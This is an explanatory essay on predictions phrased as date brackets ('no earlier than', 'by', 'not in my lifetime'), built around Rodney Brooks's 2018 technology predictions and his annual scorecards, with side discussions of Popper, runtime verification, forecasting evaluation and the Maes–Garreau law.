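# Predictions Phrased as Date Brackets: "No Earlier Than", "By" and "Not in My Lifetime"

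## How the date-bracketed format works and where it came from

A date bracket is a prediction that puts a lower limit, an upper limit or both on when an event will happen. People who doubt technology forecasts often use this form, with phrases such as "no earlier than 2028", "by 2027" or "not in my lifetime", and rarely attach a probability. The best-documented collection is by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who published his predictions on 1 January 2018 and has graded them every year since.

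One entry on the list concerns the next launch of people into orbit on an American rocket, which was then scheduled for 2018. Brooks gave three dates: no earlier than 2019, by 2021, and by 2022 for a second company. *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01* (Brooks, 2021) records that SpaceX launched two NASA astronauts on 30 May 2020, so the first two dates held. Boeing, the second company, had still not flown a crew when 2022 ended. The 2022 date was the first upper limit on the list to fail, and Brooks (2023), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01*, graded it "too optimistic".

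### The list and its purpose

Brooks co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and is a former director of MIT's computer science and AI laboratories, according to *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?*, Los Angeles Times columnist Michael Hiltzik's article on the sixth scorecard. By the end of 2017, Brooks had spent months writing against what he saw as hype about AI. His complaint about the whole genre, including his own essays, was that physicists, entrepreneurs and academics were making wild predictions and bore "no responsibility for being right or wrong". So he wrote down his predictions with dates attached and left them on his blog, where anyone could hold him to them.

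Brooks (2022) also wanted his dates to persuade people that new technology would take longer to arrive than they expected. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01*, he recalls that people expected truck drivers to lose their jobs very soon, or expected safe roads and a human refuge on Mars just as soon. His list covers the three subjects where he thought other people's forecasts were worst: self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and space travel.

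Brooks bases his dates mainly on how developed a technology already is. If nobody has yet demonstrated it in a laboratory, he puts it a very long way off, even when the physics allows it. A technology that exists only as a prototype is still a long way off. One that companies already deploy at scale, and that needs only gradual improvement, may come fairly soon, unless customers don't want it. His example of slow adoption is IPv6, the internet addressing scheme that engineers defined in 1996 because the old one was running out of addresses. By his rules of thumb, he would have expected everyone to be using it by about 2010. At the end of 2017, its share ranged from under 2% to just over 20%, depending on the kind of traffic. His second example is SpaceX's Falcon Heavy rocket, which the company announced in 2011 for a first flight in 2013 and which had yet to fly when he wrote.

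The 32-year horizon is partly a joke. Brooks chose it because 32 is a power of two and because the period ends on 1 January 2050, days after his 95th birthday, when he expected to be too tired to keep arguing about who was right. The 2018 post contains no timetable for checking the results. Brooks (2019) added one a year later in the first review, saying he would try to repeat it "every year for 32 years, if I last that long". In later scorecards, he treats the 32 reviews as part of the original promise.

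### The forms a date can take

Brooks labels his predictions NET ("no earlier than" a given date), BY (by a given date) or NIML ("not in my lifetime"). A NET date and a BY date for the same event form a window. The table groups the 43 rows of the 2018 list by type of date.

| Form | What it claims | Cars | Robotics and AI | Space | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NET | The event will not happen before the start of the stated year | 14 | 8 | 6 | 28 |
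| BY | The event will have happened by the end of the stated year | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Window | Both of the above | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| NIML | The event will not happen before 2050 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| All | | 18 | 14 | 11 | 43 |

Of the 43 rows, 34 set only a lower limit, which fits a list written to temper expectations. A lower limit doesn't imply that the event will ever happen. Brooks dated his prediction that any American with enough money could buy a flying car NET 2036, but he noted "a real possibility" that this would not happen by 2050.

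The rows vary in form. Some split one technology into stages. For example, a robot that can find its way around almost any American home gets NET 2026 for a laboratory demonstration, NET 2030 for an expensive product and NET 2035 for an affordable one. The row on conversational agents has a NET date for the demonstration but only "2025", with no label, for deployment. One of the four BY predictions, that academics would start to grumble about the limits of deep learning (the neural-network method behind most recent AI), was dated 2017, so its deadline had passed the night before he published it.

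### "No earlier than" in launch schedules

Rocket engineers were using the abbreviation NET well before 2018. NASA's *Launch Schedule* (2008) marks some dates with an asterisk that stands for "No Earlier Than (Tentative)". Kennedy Space Center Visitor Complex's *A Guide to Acronyms Used at Kennedy Space Center* (2024) explains to tourists that NET is the earliest time a rocket could lift off, and that it may well go later. Launches need such a label because so much has to go right on the day. NASA's *Launch Schedule 101* lists the payload, rocket, communications, launch pad, weather, and a free slot on the military range that tracks the flight. A problem with any of these can delay a launch, and hardly anything brings one forward. When Boeing's first crewed flight slipped past Brooks's 2022 limit, NASA listed it as "NET July 21, 2023".

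Brooks does not say where he got the term "no earlier than" (NET). He probably took it from spaceflight, which he had followed since his childhood in South Australia, where his father worked on rocket engines. In a launch schedule, NET refers to a flight that somebody intends to make, and the operator moves the date whenever the plan slips. Brooks applied it to other people's plans, and sometimes to things nobody was planning. He also meant his dates to stay fixed. He left the 2018 post unedited, typos included, and copied its tables into each new scorecard, although one date in the scorecards did later change.

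### The colour code

Brooks introduced a colour code in his first review, in January 2019. Green means that a date proved accurate, as when the event in a BY 2018 prediction happened by the end of 2018, or the event in a NET 2019 prediction did not. Red means that he was too pessimistic, because the event happened before its NET date, or before 2050 for an NIML. Blue means that he was too optimistic, because a BY date passed without the event happening. He reserved a paler blue for a NET that had turned green but whose event still had not happened years later.

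The colours show whether a prediction was wrong and in which direction. The direction interested Brooks most because his critics called him a pessimist, and only a red grade would prove them right.

All five grades in the first review were green. One was an early call, a grade given before the date has arrived. Brooks had predicted that two paying customers would not loop around the Moon on a Falcon Heavy before 2020, and he marked this correct a year ahead because SpaceX had moved the trip to a different rocket and to 2023. The first red came in January 2021, for his prediction that venture capitalists would not see through "X + Deep Learning" business plans before 2021. He decided that many of them already had, and blamed his mistake on frustration with investors.

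The pale blue followed in January 2022, for the prediction that no public freeway would have a lane reserved for driverless cars before 2021. None did, so the NET held, but nobody was trying to build one. Brooks had assumed that engineers would take this route because it looked practical to him, and he now asked whether he deserved any credit for predicting a delay in something no one was working on. By January 2023 the tally stood at 14 greens and one red, with one date in each shade of blue.

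Brooks (2025) later added a grade called "hemming and hawing", for events that seem to have come early but fall short of what companies had promised, such as driverless taxis that depend on remote staff.

### The end of the long tables

Most of the dates on the list fell in its first decade, so later yearly reviews would have fewer predictions to score. In the eighth review, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judged that the predictions had held up well and that he had been "a little too optimistic" overall. He also announced that he would drop the tables. On 26 July 2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) printed them for the last time, in shortened form, and judged seven more predictions early, with dates from 2026 to 2028.

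That left 19 predictions open, none of them due before 2030: nine about cars, seven about robotics and AI, and three about space. Five of the 19 are NIMLs. Brooks counts each date here as a separate prediction, so his window for dexterous robot hands (NET 2030, BY 2040) counts as two. He will review each remaining date when it arrives.

Alongside them he now tracks five newer predictions, on quantum computers, self-driving cars, humanoid robots, neural computation and large language models. In these he predicts whether certain things will happen from 2026 through 2035, mostly without saying when in that period. The one on humanoid robots is still effectively a NET, because he predicts that the dexterity of machines in real use will stay "pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036".

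### Resolution, calibration and probability

Before anyone can colour a date, someone has to decide whether the event happened and, if so, on what day. Forecasters call this decision resolution and the day the event date. Resolution criteria are the written rules, fixed in advance, for making that decision. Some entries on the list hardly need them. For example, Brooks predicted that a private company would launch people on a suborbital flight by the end of 2018, and Virgin Galactic clearly did so on 13 December that year.

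He wrote detailed criteria for flying cars. The vehicle must be able to go anywhere a car can, and its driver must need only a few hours of training and no pilot's licence. The driver must also be able to travel 100 miles in office clothes, much of the way by air, without filing a special plan. He was this specific because of a recent exchange on Twitter. He had remarked that astronauts first reached the Moon without machine learning, and someone replied that the Apollo navigation software used a statistical filter and that this counted as machine learning. He expected similar arguments from people keen to show that his events had already occurred. He wrote no criteria for other entries and acknowledged this, remarking about the venture capitalists that there would be "no way to know when things change exactly".

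Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts. If it rained on about 70% of the days when a weather forecaster gave a 70% chance of rain, the forecaster was well calibrated at that level. If it rained on 40% of them, the forecaster was overconfident. Checking calibration therefore requires stated probabilities, and a date limit does not include one.

Suppose one person thinks there is a 1% chance of household robots before 2028, and another thinks the chance is 30% but still expects them later. Both can honestly write "NET 2028". If the robots arrive in 2027, both get the same red mark, even though the first person was much more confident that they wouldn't. If the robots don't arrive before 2028, both get the same green mark.

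Brooks's comments suggest that his confidence varied a good deal in ways the labels don't show. He was "confident" that no commercial Hyperloop, a scheme for sending passenger capsules through tubes at very high speed, would run within 32 years. He added "(I hope!)" to the upper limit on dexterous hands. He gave cargo on Mars the date NET 2026 but wrote that he thought 2026 was optimistic, so a landing in 2025 would presumably have astonished him, though readers can't tell how much from the date alone.

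## What each phrase claims and what could prove it wrong

A date limit determines which outcomes would make the forecaster wrong, though it doesn't show how confident the forecaster is. Let T be the date of the event. If the event never happens, T is infinite, and so later than any calendar date. "NET 2028" then means that T is 1 January 2028 or later, and "BY 2027" means that T is 31 December 2027 or earlier. A window combines the two limits. Brooks predicted that the first major city would set aside a sizeable district for driverless cars NET 2027 and BY 2031, so T has to fall between the start of 2027 and the end of 2031. NIML works like NET 2050.

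On these readings, exactly one of NET 2028 and BY 2027 is true, whatever T turns out to be. A sceptic who writes NET 2028 is therefore claiming only that BY 2027 is false.

In real disputes, the dates rarely line up so neatly. When Brooks wrote his list, SpaceX was promising cargo on Mars by 2022. He could have contradicted the company with NET 2023, but he wrote NET 2026. If the cargo had landed in 2024, both sides would have been wrong. The later date added three years in which a landing would have proved Brooks wrong, but his prediction held. In January 2026, he reported that SpaceX's Mars rocket had still not reached orbit.

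A lower limit gets bolder as its date gets later, because it rules out more years. NET 2019, the earliest on the list, ruled out only 2018. NET 2048, for a robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog, ruled out thirty years. An upper limit gets bolder as its date gets earlier.

### If the event never happens

An event that never happens counts as later than any date, so every "no earlier than" and "not in my lifetime" prediction about it is true, and every "by" prediction is false. A prediction that gives both an earliest and a latest date is right about the earliest and wrong about the latest.

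Readers tend to read more than this into a phrase like "no earlier than 2036". One reader, who worked on the forecasting site Metaculus, asked Brooks whether each event had a 50% chance of happening by its date. Brooks replied that he was "100% sure" the events would not happen before their NET dates, but was "not saying that things will occur in the named year".

Brooks himself has not always treated NET as only a lower limit. In January 2024, he wrote that his NET 2027 for electric cars "now looks at risk", because Americans were taking them up more slowly. In July 2026, he said that two of his dates for robots that can navigate a home, NET 2030 and NET 2035, were "in real danger", because no laboratory had demonstrated one. But slow progress makes a lower limit more likely to hold. It undermines the expectation that the product will arrive around the stated year, which NET doesn't express,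 even if its author had it in mind.

Brooks now thinks his dates for people using cargo on Mars (no earlier than, or NET, 2032) and for a permanent colony there (NET 2036) were wildly optimistic. But he still expects to mark both predictions "not wrong" when those years arrive, because a NET prediction is wrong only if the event happens before the date.

### Refutation, confirmation and the calendar

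The table shows what would settle each form, for predictions published on 1 January 2018. The last two rows are undated claims, for comparison.

| Form | Meaning | What refutes it | Earliest day for that | What confirms it | Earliest day for that |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NET 2028 | T is 1 January 2028 or later | The event happens before 2028 | Any day from publication | 2028 begins without the event | 1 January 2028 |
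| BY 2027 | T is 31 December 2027 or earlier | 2028 begins without the event | 1 January 2028 | The event happens before 2028 | Any day from publication |
| NET 2027, BY 2031 | T is from 1 January 2027 to 31 December 2031 | The event happens before 2027, or 2032 begins without it | Any day from publication | The event happens from 2027 to 2031 | 1 January 2027 |
| NIML | T is 1 January 2050 or later | The event happens before 2050 | Any day from publication | 2050 begins without the event | 1 January 2050 |
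| "It will happen some day" | T is finite | Nothing | Never | The event happens | Any day from publication |
| "It will never happen" | T is infinite | The event happens | Any day from publication | Nothing | Never |

If the event happens before the stated date, it disproves a NET prediction and confirms a BY prediction. Otherwise, neither can be settled until its date arrives. SpaceX's first astronaut launch, in May 2020, confirmed a BY 2021 prediction nineteen months before the deadline. Failed BY predictions get less notice, because a missed deadline gives nobody an event to report. Brooks reprints a chart of twenty predictions about self-driving cars that major executives had made by 2017. Eighteen of them had target years up to 2025, and all eighteen failed when those years ended without the predicted event.

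This asymmetry has caused trouble in tests of AI forecasters. Researchers often test a language model on questions whose answers they already know, asking it to predict as if from an earlier date. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine a time traveller from 2035 who asks whether humanity will find alien life before 2040. The answer must be yes, because in 2035 only a discovery could have settled the question. The timing can also reveal that the answer is no. If a model is asked to predict from 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth will live to 100, and it knows its examiners are working in 2025, it can infer that she did not, since she would have reached 100 only in 2026.

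Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in a test set built by Halawi and colleagues had resolved early in this way, so answering them took no forecasting. In another set, they found that the share was at least 10%. They propose keeping only questions for which the examiners could by now have verified any of the possible answers.

The same rule suits a list of date brackets. If a partway tally of Brooks's results includes every prediction settled so far, the ones with later dates can only be failed NETs and successful BYs. Counting only predictions whose dates have arrived avoids this bias.

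The two dates in a window can't both be wrong, because an event that comes too early for the NET date still meets the BY date. Someone who grades them separately, as Brooks does, will therefore always find at least one correct. Brooks gave the "next big thing" in AI after deep learning a window of NET 2023 and BY 2027. He decided that large language models became that next big thing in 2023, which made both dates right, and admitted that he "was lucky on that date". ChatGPT was already in the public mind in December 2022. If he had dated the event to that month, the BY date would still have been right, but the NET date would have been wrong, and so would the window as a single claim about when the event would happen.

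### Popper's ravens and the use of a deadline

An undated claim can be settled in only one direction, and the philosopher Karl Popper built his account of science around that fact. One white raven would refute a general law such as "all ravens are black", but no number of black ravens can prove it. The claim that a white raven exists somewhere can be proved by finding one, but no search can refute it, because the bird may be somewhere nobody has looked. Popper accepted the law as scientific, since an observation could overturn it, and classed the bare claim that something exists as untestable when it stands alone.

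"Household robots will arrive some day" is untestable in the same way, except that the search is over time instead of space. If none have arrived by 2100, the claim still hasn't been refuted. A deadline makes it testable by limiting the search. If someone predicts household robots by 2027, the prediction can no longer come true after 1 January 2028 begins. Popper used an example from chemistry to show how extra detail makes a claim of existence testable. Attempts to find element 72, now called hafnium, failed until Niels Bohr used his theory to predict several of its properties, which gave chemists something definite to look for.

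For a sceptic, a date has the opposite benefit of making a claim possible to confirm. Building a household robot would refute "there will never be household robots", but no observation could confirm it. "NET 2028" rules out household robots only before 2028, so it can be confirmed when that year begins. It is also a much weaker claim, so a sceptic who believes "never" and writes "NET 2028" has tested only a small part of that belief.

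A date limits a NET in time but not in place, so to confirm one, someone has to be satisfied that the event didn't happen anywhere within its scope before that date. For the electric-car share of US sales, a single series of sales figures is enough. For a laboratory demonstration of a home robot, the evidence is that no laboratory has announced one. That is decent evidence, since a laboratory would normally want to announce it, but it isn't a complete search. Popper also pointed out that a determined defender can always dispute the observation that is supposed to refute a claim, which is easy when the event is loosely worded.

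Computer scientists make these distinctions precise in runtime verification, where a program called a monitor checks another system's behaviour against a rule. Like someone grading a forecast, it does this using only what has happened so far. *Time for Timed Monitorability* (Grosen, Kauffman and colleagues, 2025) uses three verdicts: "satisfied" if the rule holds in every possible continuation, "violated" if it fails in every one, and "inconclusive" otherwise. The paper's rule "there is no request during the first second" is a "no earlier than" claim on a scale of one second.

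One of their worked examples combines an upper limit with a lower one. The rule requires event *a* to occur within ten units of time and forbids event *b* for the first twenty. Suppose *a* occurs at time 3 and an irrelevant event occurs at time 7. The verdict at time 7 is "inconclusive", because *b* could still come too soon. By time 22, with no further events, the verdict is "satisfied" simply because enough time has passed, just as one of Brooks's NETs turns green on New Year's Day. If the first *a* had come at time 11, the verdict would have been "violated".

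Grosen and colleagues also describe rules that no observation can settle, such as "every request is eventually granted". However long monitoring continues, a pending request may still be granted, and a later one may never be. Technology commentary includes similar claims, such as "Every AI boom ends in disappointment sooner or later". This sets no deadline for any boom and no limit on how many booms there may be, so evidence can neither confirm nor refute it.

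### How many of the dates need nothing to happen

The 43 rows of the 2018 list contain 53 separate dates, because some rows have two or three. The last column counts the NETs and NIMLs, which come true if the event never happens.

| Subject | NET | BY | NIML | Year with no label | All dates | True if nothing happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 15 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 19 | 18 (95%) |
| Robotics and AI | 13 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 20 | 14 (70%) |
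| Space | 8 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 14 | 10 (71%) |
| All | 36 | 10 | 6 | 1 | 53 | 42 (79%) |

So about four-fifths of the dates, and nearly all of those for cars, come true if the event never happens. Each of those limits could have failed, so this isn't a fault in itself. But we can learn little from the number of correct dates without knowing how likely the events looked at the time. Brooks seems to have known that his BY dates were the riskier ones. A few days after publishing, he told a reader that he felt comfortable with all his predictions and worried only that he had "used too many BY's".

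The only year without a label is 2025, for deploying conversational agents. It would be true if read as a NET, which would raise the share in the table to 43 of 53, or 81%, but false if read as a BY, going by Brooks's account of the technology. In the comment beside it, he predicted a "fast track" from laboratory to deployment, which makes the year sound like an upper limit or a target. Brooks treated it that way in January 2026, when he wrote that he had been too optimistic.

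The oddest entry is "BY 2017", for academic grumbling about the limits of deep learning. Its deadline had already passed, so no later event could make it true or false. Brooks commented, "Oh, this is already happening", and added that the pace would pick up. That addition was the only prediction in the row, and it had no date. A year later, Brooks marked the entry correct. He cited a wave of research from 2017 on fake images that fool neural networks, which is relevant to the claim. He also cited two papers from 2018 about networks that misread ordinary objects, such as a school bus lying on its side. Those came after the deadline, so they support only the undated remark about the pace. The entry is fine as a statement of what he thought was happening, but it shouldn't count as a successful forecast.

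### What two lower limits leave out

An early commenter thought the list had two inventions in the wrong order. It gave NET 2030 for dexterous robot hands and NET 2048 for the robot dog, but in evolution dog-level intelligence came many millions of years before skilled hands. Brooks replied that he had used NET dates for both, "so in some sense did not specify an actual order".

This is right about NETs. If hands come no earlier than 2030 and dogs no earlier than 2048, then dogs in 2050 and hands in 2060 would satisfy both. Two lower limits never fix an order, however far apart they are. But Brooks had forgotten that his row on hands also includes BY 2040. If hands arrive by the end of 2040 and dogs no earlier than the start of 2048, hands come first by at least seven years, so the reader had understood the list correctly.

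Two dated events have a definite order only if the upper limit on one falls before the lower limit on the other. Otherwise, any order has to follow from the events themselves, as when flying cars must make up 0.01% of American cars before they can make up 0.1%. Another reader argued that the order of inventions in the list was more informative than the dates, and Brooks agreed that sequencing was "definitely part of my analysis". The list has so few upper limits that most of that sequencing is missing from the predictions he can be held to.

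### Early calls

A prediction can safely be graded before its date if the event has already happened. It is doubtful to mark a NET correct, or a BY missed, while there is still time for the event. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) uses the term "definitive prefix" for a stretch of behaviour that allows a yes or no "without further observation". Eight and a half years without a care robot are not a definitive prefix for NET 2028, because the robot could still appear next month. Under the strict definition that Grosen and colleagues use, such early grading is never justified.

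Sometimes an observer does know enough to rule out the remaining possibilities. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) describe a monitor that can use a model of the system it is watching. In one example, the model guarantees that either an error or a harmless signal will occur, but not both, and only once. A monitor that detects the harmless signal can immediately announce that no error will ever happen, provided the model is correct.

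A "no earlier than" prediction is confirmed when its date arrives without the event, or when known facts rule out the event before then. It is practically certain when the event could still happen before that date, but only through something informed people don't expect, such as a company reversing its plans. Calling the prediction practically certain is therefore still a forecast about the remaining time.

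In July 2026, Brooks made seven such calls, marking six NETs correct and one BY missed. He put one asterisk beside dates about six months away and two beside those about eighteen months away. He argued each case, but the timing had more to do with clearing out his tables than with new evidence. Including the Hyperloop, an NIML he had called earlier, at least eight of the 34 grades he had given by then were still forecasts about the time remaining.

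Brooks graded his prediction for the Falcon Heavy Moon trip (NET 2020) in January 2019. By then, SpaceX had given the job to another rocket, still in development, and the planned date had slipped by five years in a single year. The prediction could fail only if SpaceX reversed its decision and flew the passengers within twelve months.

The early call was sound, although a company's plan is not always a firm basis for one. Late in 2025, Blue Origin announced that it would expand its suborbital flights from one launch site to three, then at the end of January 2026 it suspended them for two years. But this entry specified SpaceX's own rocket, so only SpaceX could have made the event happen, and a crewed flight around the Moon takes long preparation. The start of 2020 confirmed the call. The green mark doesn't show that the trip, as he had worded it, had been abandoned rather than delayed, because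 a NET is correct in either case.

**Electric cars.** Brooks predicted that battery-electric cars would reach 30% of US car sales no earlier than 2027. In the quarterly figures he collected, their share rose from 5.3% at the start of 2022 to a record 10.5% in the third quarter of 2025, when buyers were hurrying to beat the end of a federal tax credit. Reaching 30% in even one quarter would have required almost three times that record. In July 2026, Brooks added that carmakers had cut production, so they would have few extra cars to sell even if demand rose.

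If the 30% refers to a whole year's sales, which the entry doesn't specify, arithmetic can confirm the NET before the year is over. Suppose electric cars' share is 8% and total sales are spread evenly over the months. After September, electric cars would need 96% of all sales in the last quarter to bring the year up to 30%. After October, they would need 140% of the remaining sales, which is impossible, so the NET would be confirmed with two months left. In July it was only practically certain, though about as close to certain as an unconfirmed prediction can be.

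It was also wise to wait that long because in early 2023 the trend seemed to suggest that his prediction would fail. Brooks recalled in January 2024 that his date had looked pessimistic a year earlier. The date is also easy to misread by a year. In January 2026 he argued that the share would not reach even 12% in 2027, and that "30% is just not going to happen". But NET 2027 allows 30% in 2027, so only sales up to the end of 2026 could have proved him wrong.

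**Care robots.** The weakest of the three calls concerns a robot that can physically help elderly people with several tasks, such as getting out of bed, washing and using the toilet. The prediction was NET 2028, and Brooks declared it correct with seventeen months to go. He argued that eight years had brought no real visible progress, and that nobody had a demonstration that worked "again and again" for even one of the tasks. In January, he had said that a few laboratories had demonstrated single tasks, but argued that no existing robot could sense and control force well enough to support a person safely.

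These are good reasons to expect the NET to hold, but unlike a cancelled flight or a sales figure, they depend on a judgement about how fast research will move, which is what the original prediction was about. No single company's decision could rule the event out, since any laboratory in the world might attempt it. Brooks argued in July that nobody would have *deployed* such a robot by 2028, but the 2018 entry doesn't mention deployment, although the entry just below it, on package delivery, gives separate dates for a laboratory demonstration and for deployed systems. So if a laboratory showed a robot in late 2027 that could reliably help someone out of bed and onto the toilet, a critic could fairly say that the prediction had failed. Until 1 January 2028, the accurate grade for the prediction is "open, and likely to hold".

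## Not in my lifetime as a date

"Not in my lifetime" (NIML) is the only one of Brooks's labels that has no year, and people use the phrase in three ways. Literally, it means the event won't happen before the speaker dies. A forecaster can also pick a fixed date to stand in for that death, as Brooks did with 2050. In ordinary talk, it often just means "not for a very long time".

All three meanings appear on the page of Brooks's first review. Brooks used "not in my lifetime" (NIML) for 2050. One reader told him he was "short about 25 NIML's", because truly driverless cars would not come to open roads "ever". Another reader, aged 57, expected to see them "in my lifetime". That reader would turn 95 around 2057, so could live to see an event in 2053 that Brooks's list would still label "not in my lifetime".

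Taken literally, "not in my lifetime" ends the prediction when the speaker dies, but nobody knows that date in advance, and it has nothing to do with the technology. If the speaker dies a week later, the prediction comes true after being tested for only a week. The same words are also a bolder claim from a healthy 30-year-old than from someone of 80. The loose meaning, "a very long time", could be ten years or two hundred, so it sets no end. Only a fixed date lets people who know nothing about Brooks's health check the list on the same day and expect to agree, provided they also agree on whether the event has happened.

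Brooks changed the wording of that date slightly. In the 2018 post, he defined NIML as "not until after January 1st, 2050". A year later it was "not until beyond December 31st, 2049", and by 2024 he had shortened it to "not before 2050". The first two differ by one day, so an event on 1 January 2050 would refute the original wording but not the later one. In 2019, he listed small edits to his tables, but this change wasn't among them. He also called 31 December 2049 the last day of the first half of the century, and a reader objected that the half-century ends a year later. Brooks agreed that this was "very pedantic". Still, a grader who relied on that description instead of the date would wait until 2051.

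The date marks the end of Brooks's 32-year horizon and doesn't estimate when any particular event will happen. He applied "not in my lifetime" to both a regular Hyperloop service and a robot with any real idea of its own existence, so readers can't tell which he thought was further away.

### A verdict the author may not see

Normally, Brooks's NIMLs can't be confirmed before 2050. He was 63 when he published the list, and most men of that age don't live to 95. In January 2026, he noted that he would be 81 when his newer ten-year predictions ended, and wondered whether he would be "still coherent enough" to review them. The NIMLs run for another fourteen years, so someone else may have to review those.

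A working Hyperloop line could prove Brooks wrong at any point in his life, but he may not be alive to get the credit if he is right. An optimist who promises something "in my lifetime" is harder to hold to account, because only the speaker's death can prove that promise wrong.

The main drawback of a NIML is slow feedback. If the prediction is right, neither its author nor his readers can confirm it for 32 years, so they can't use it to judge how well he forecasts at that range. Grading early is tempting, and Brooks has done it once.

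### The Hyperloop entry

The entry reads "Regular service of Hyperloop between two cities". When Brooks wrote it, nobody had demonstrated anything close to the concept. He listed unsolved engineering problems, such as keeping passengers alive in sealed capsules, getting capsules past stations where they don't stop, and dealing with one that gets stuck a hundred miles from the nearest station. He thought there might be a significant demonstration by 2050, but he expected no commercially viable passenger system by then. The entry itself doesn't mention passengers, so people could disagree about whether a regular freight line between two cities would count.

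In January 2024, Brooks (2024) marked the hyperloop entry correct, "26 years early", because "no-one is still working on this in an operating company". Hyperloop One, the most prominent developer, had just closed. But McBride (2023), in *Once buzzy startup Hyperloop One to shutter after its sci-fi transit project*, named three other companies that were still building prototypes: Hardt Hyperloop, Hyperloop Transportation Technologies and Swisspod.

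In November 2025, Swisspod (2025) announced a hyperloop test run at 102 km/h on a 520-metre track in Colorado. The company reached 146 km/h on 9 May 2026, according to Outsourcing Today's *Swisspod hits new hyperloop speed record, begins AERYS 2 Development* (2026). Yet in July 2026, Brooks wrote that "the last of the hyperloop companies" had gone out of business. Brooks also wrote in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that all the companies formed to commercialise hyperloop had shut down.

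Even a real closure may not last. newmobility.news' *Hyperloop dream hits another wall as Dutch pioneer Hardt goes bankrupt* (2026) reported that Hardt went bankrupt in March 2026. Eight months later, investors put several million euros into the Hardt group, and Germany's research minister planned to allocate €100 million to a national hyperloop framework, according to IO+'s *Hardt Hyperloop makes a comeback with a multi-million investment* (2026). Between the bankruptcy and the new investment, Elon Musk, who popularised the concept in 2013, proposed a 200-mph "hyperloop" tunnel from Austin to San Antonio. *Musk pitches 200-mph Austin-San Antonio ‘Hyperloop’ tunnel, again* (Lambert, 2026) noted that he had been making versions of this promise for a decade. If anyone builds the tunnel, graders will have to decide whether it counts as a Hyperloop.

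The end of a project settles a prediction only if nobody could revive or replace the project in time. That was nearly certain for the Falcon Heavy Moon trip, which depended on one company and had twelve months left. But any company or government could build a Hyperloop, and Brooks made his call with 26 years to go. Musk's proposal, the founding of Hyperloop One, its first test with passengers and its closure all happened within ten years, so there is time for the same cycle to happen twice more before 2050. Even a 0.5% chance each year of a regular service starting would add up to about 12% over 26 years.

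Still, the prediction will probably hold. Newmobility.news pointed out that nobody has built a full commercial passenger route, that estimated construction costs often exceed those of high-speed rail, and that many designs use capsules that carry only a few dozen people. Swisspod's record speed is about an eighth of the 1,200 km/h that promoters once promised. These obstacles are better grounds for confidence than the fate of any company, but Brooks had already pointed to the engineering difficulties in 2018. They support the original prediction, which stays open until 2050.

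### Dates just inside a lifetime

People who hope for a technology may do the opposite and expect it just in time to benefit from it themselves. This suspicion is called the Maes–Garreau law. Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, raised it in a talk in Austria in 1993. She had collected public predictions that people would one day download their minds into computers, and found that every predicted date matched the year the forecaster would turn seventy. Maes didn't write up the talk or keep the data, so later writers rely on an account by her colleague Brooks in his book *Flesh and Machines*.

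Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired* magazine, named the law in 2007 after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, who had noticed the same hope about other technologies. In *The Maes-Garreau Point*, an essay on his blog The Technium, Kelly proposed that most favourable predictions about technology fall within the forecaster's lifetime. This is a weaker claim than Maes's, because a prediction for next year would also fit. Kelly gathered predictions of the singularity, the point at which superhuman AI makes the future impossible to imagine. Half of them fell within the forecaster's lifetime, assuming the forecaster lived to 100, which is weak support even for Kelly's version.

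*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) tested the stronger claim. Researchers at the Singularity Institute had compiled 257 predictions about AI from the literature, 95 of which said when it would arrive. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year for human-level AI, using the midpoint when the forecaster gave a range. The forecaster's year of death could be estimated for 55 of them. If the law held, the predicted years should have clustered around the expected years of death, but only 12 of the 55 (22%) fell within five years before or after the forecaster's expected death.

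An earlier write-up, *AI timeline predictions*, reported a similar result for a smaller sample, 6 of 37 (16%). For comparison, if predictions were spread evenly over the fifty years around the expected death, a ten-year band would contain 20% of them.

In *The Maes-Garreau Law*, AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasting, describes another check on a later version of the same database. If everyone expected AI at the end of an eighty-year life, a 30-year-old would put it fifty years away and a 70-year-old ten years away, so age and waiting time would have a correlation of −1. The actual correlation was −0.017, which is close to zero. Because this check used much the same predictions, it adds less evidence than a new sample would. AI Impacts also noted that the law might still hold for mind uploading or the singularity, since people might hope that either would save them from death, whereas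 human-level AI wouldn't obviously do so.

Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found a mistake in another part of the paper. Armstrong and Sotala had reported that experts and non-experts made similar predictions, but the two researchers had apparently mistaken a column recording how people reached their predictions for one recording whether they were experts. The lifespan test didn't use that column. Grace also noticed that the database lists several people, including Brooks, more than once, so the 55 predictions may come from fewer than 55 people.

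Armstrong and Sotala found more support for a different habit, that of predicting AI in 16 to 25 years. Of the 95 dated predictions, 34 fell in that range. They mention a common explanation, that such a date is close enough to make the forecaster's work seem relevant but too far off to be proved false during the forecaster's career. If so, forecasters may be more tempted to choose a date near the end of their careers than one near the end of their lives. A date just after retirement protects an optimist in much the same way as "in my lifetime".

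### Statements that events overtook

Some famous predictions of a long wait failed quickly. In a speech to the Aéro-Club de France on 5 November 1908, Wilbur Wright said that in 1901 he had told his brother Orville that man would not fly for fifty years. The brothers made their first powered flights on 17 December 1903. Wright was 34 when he made the prediction, so fifty years was roughly the rest of a long life, but he died in 1912, at 45. If he had said "not in my lifetime" and nobody had flown by his death, he would have been literally right 39 years before the fifty years ended.

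The evidence for the remark is a self-deprecating story Wright told from memory seven years later. Fred C. Kelly's 1943 biography of the brothers has him saying "a thousand years" instead. The flights of 1903 refute both versions, but nobody can say exactly how bold the original prediction was.

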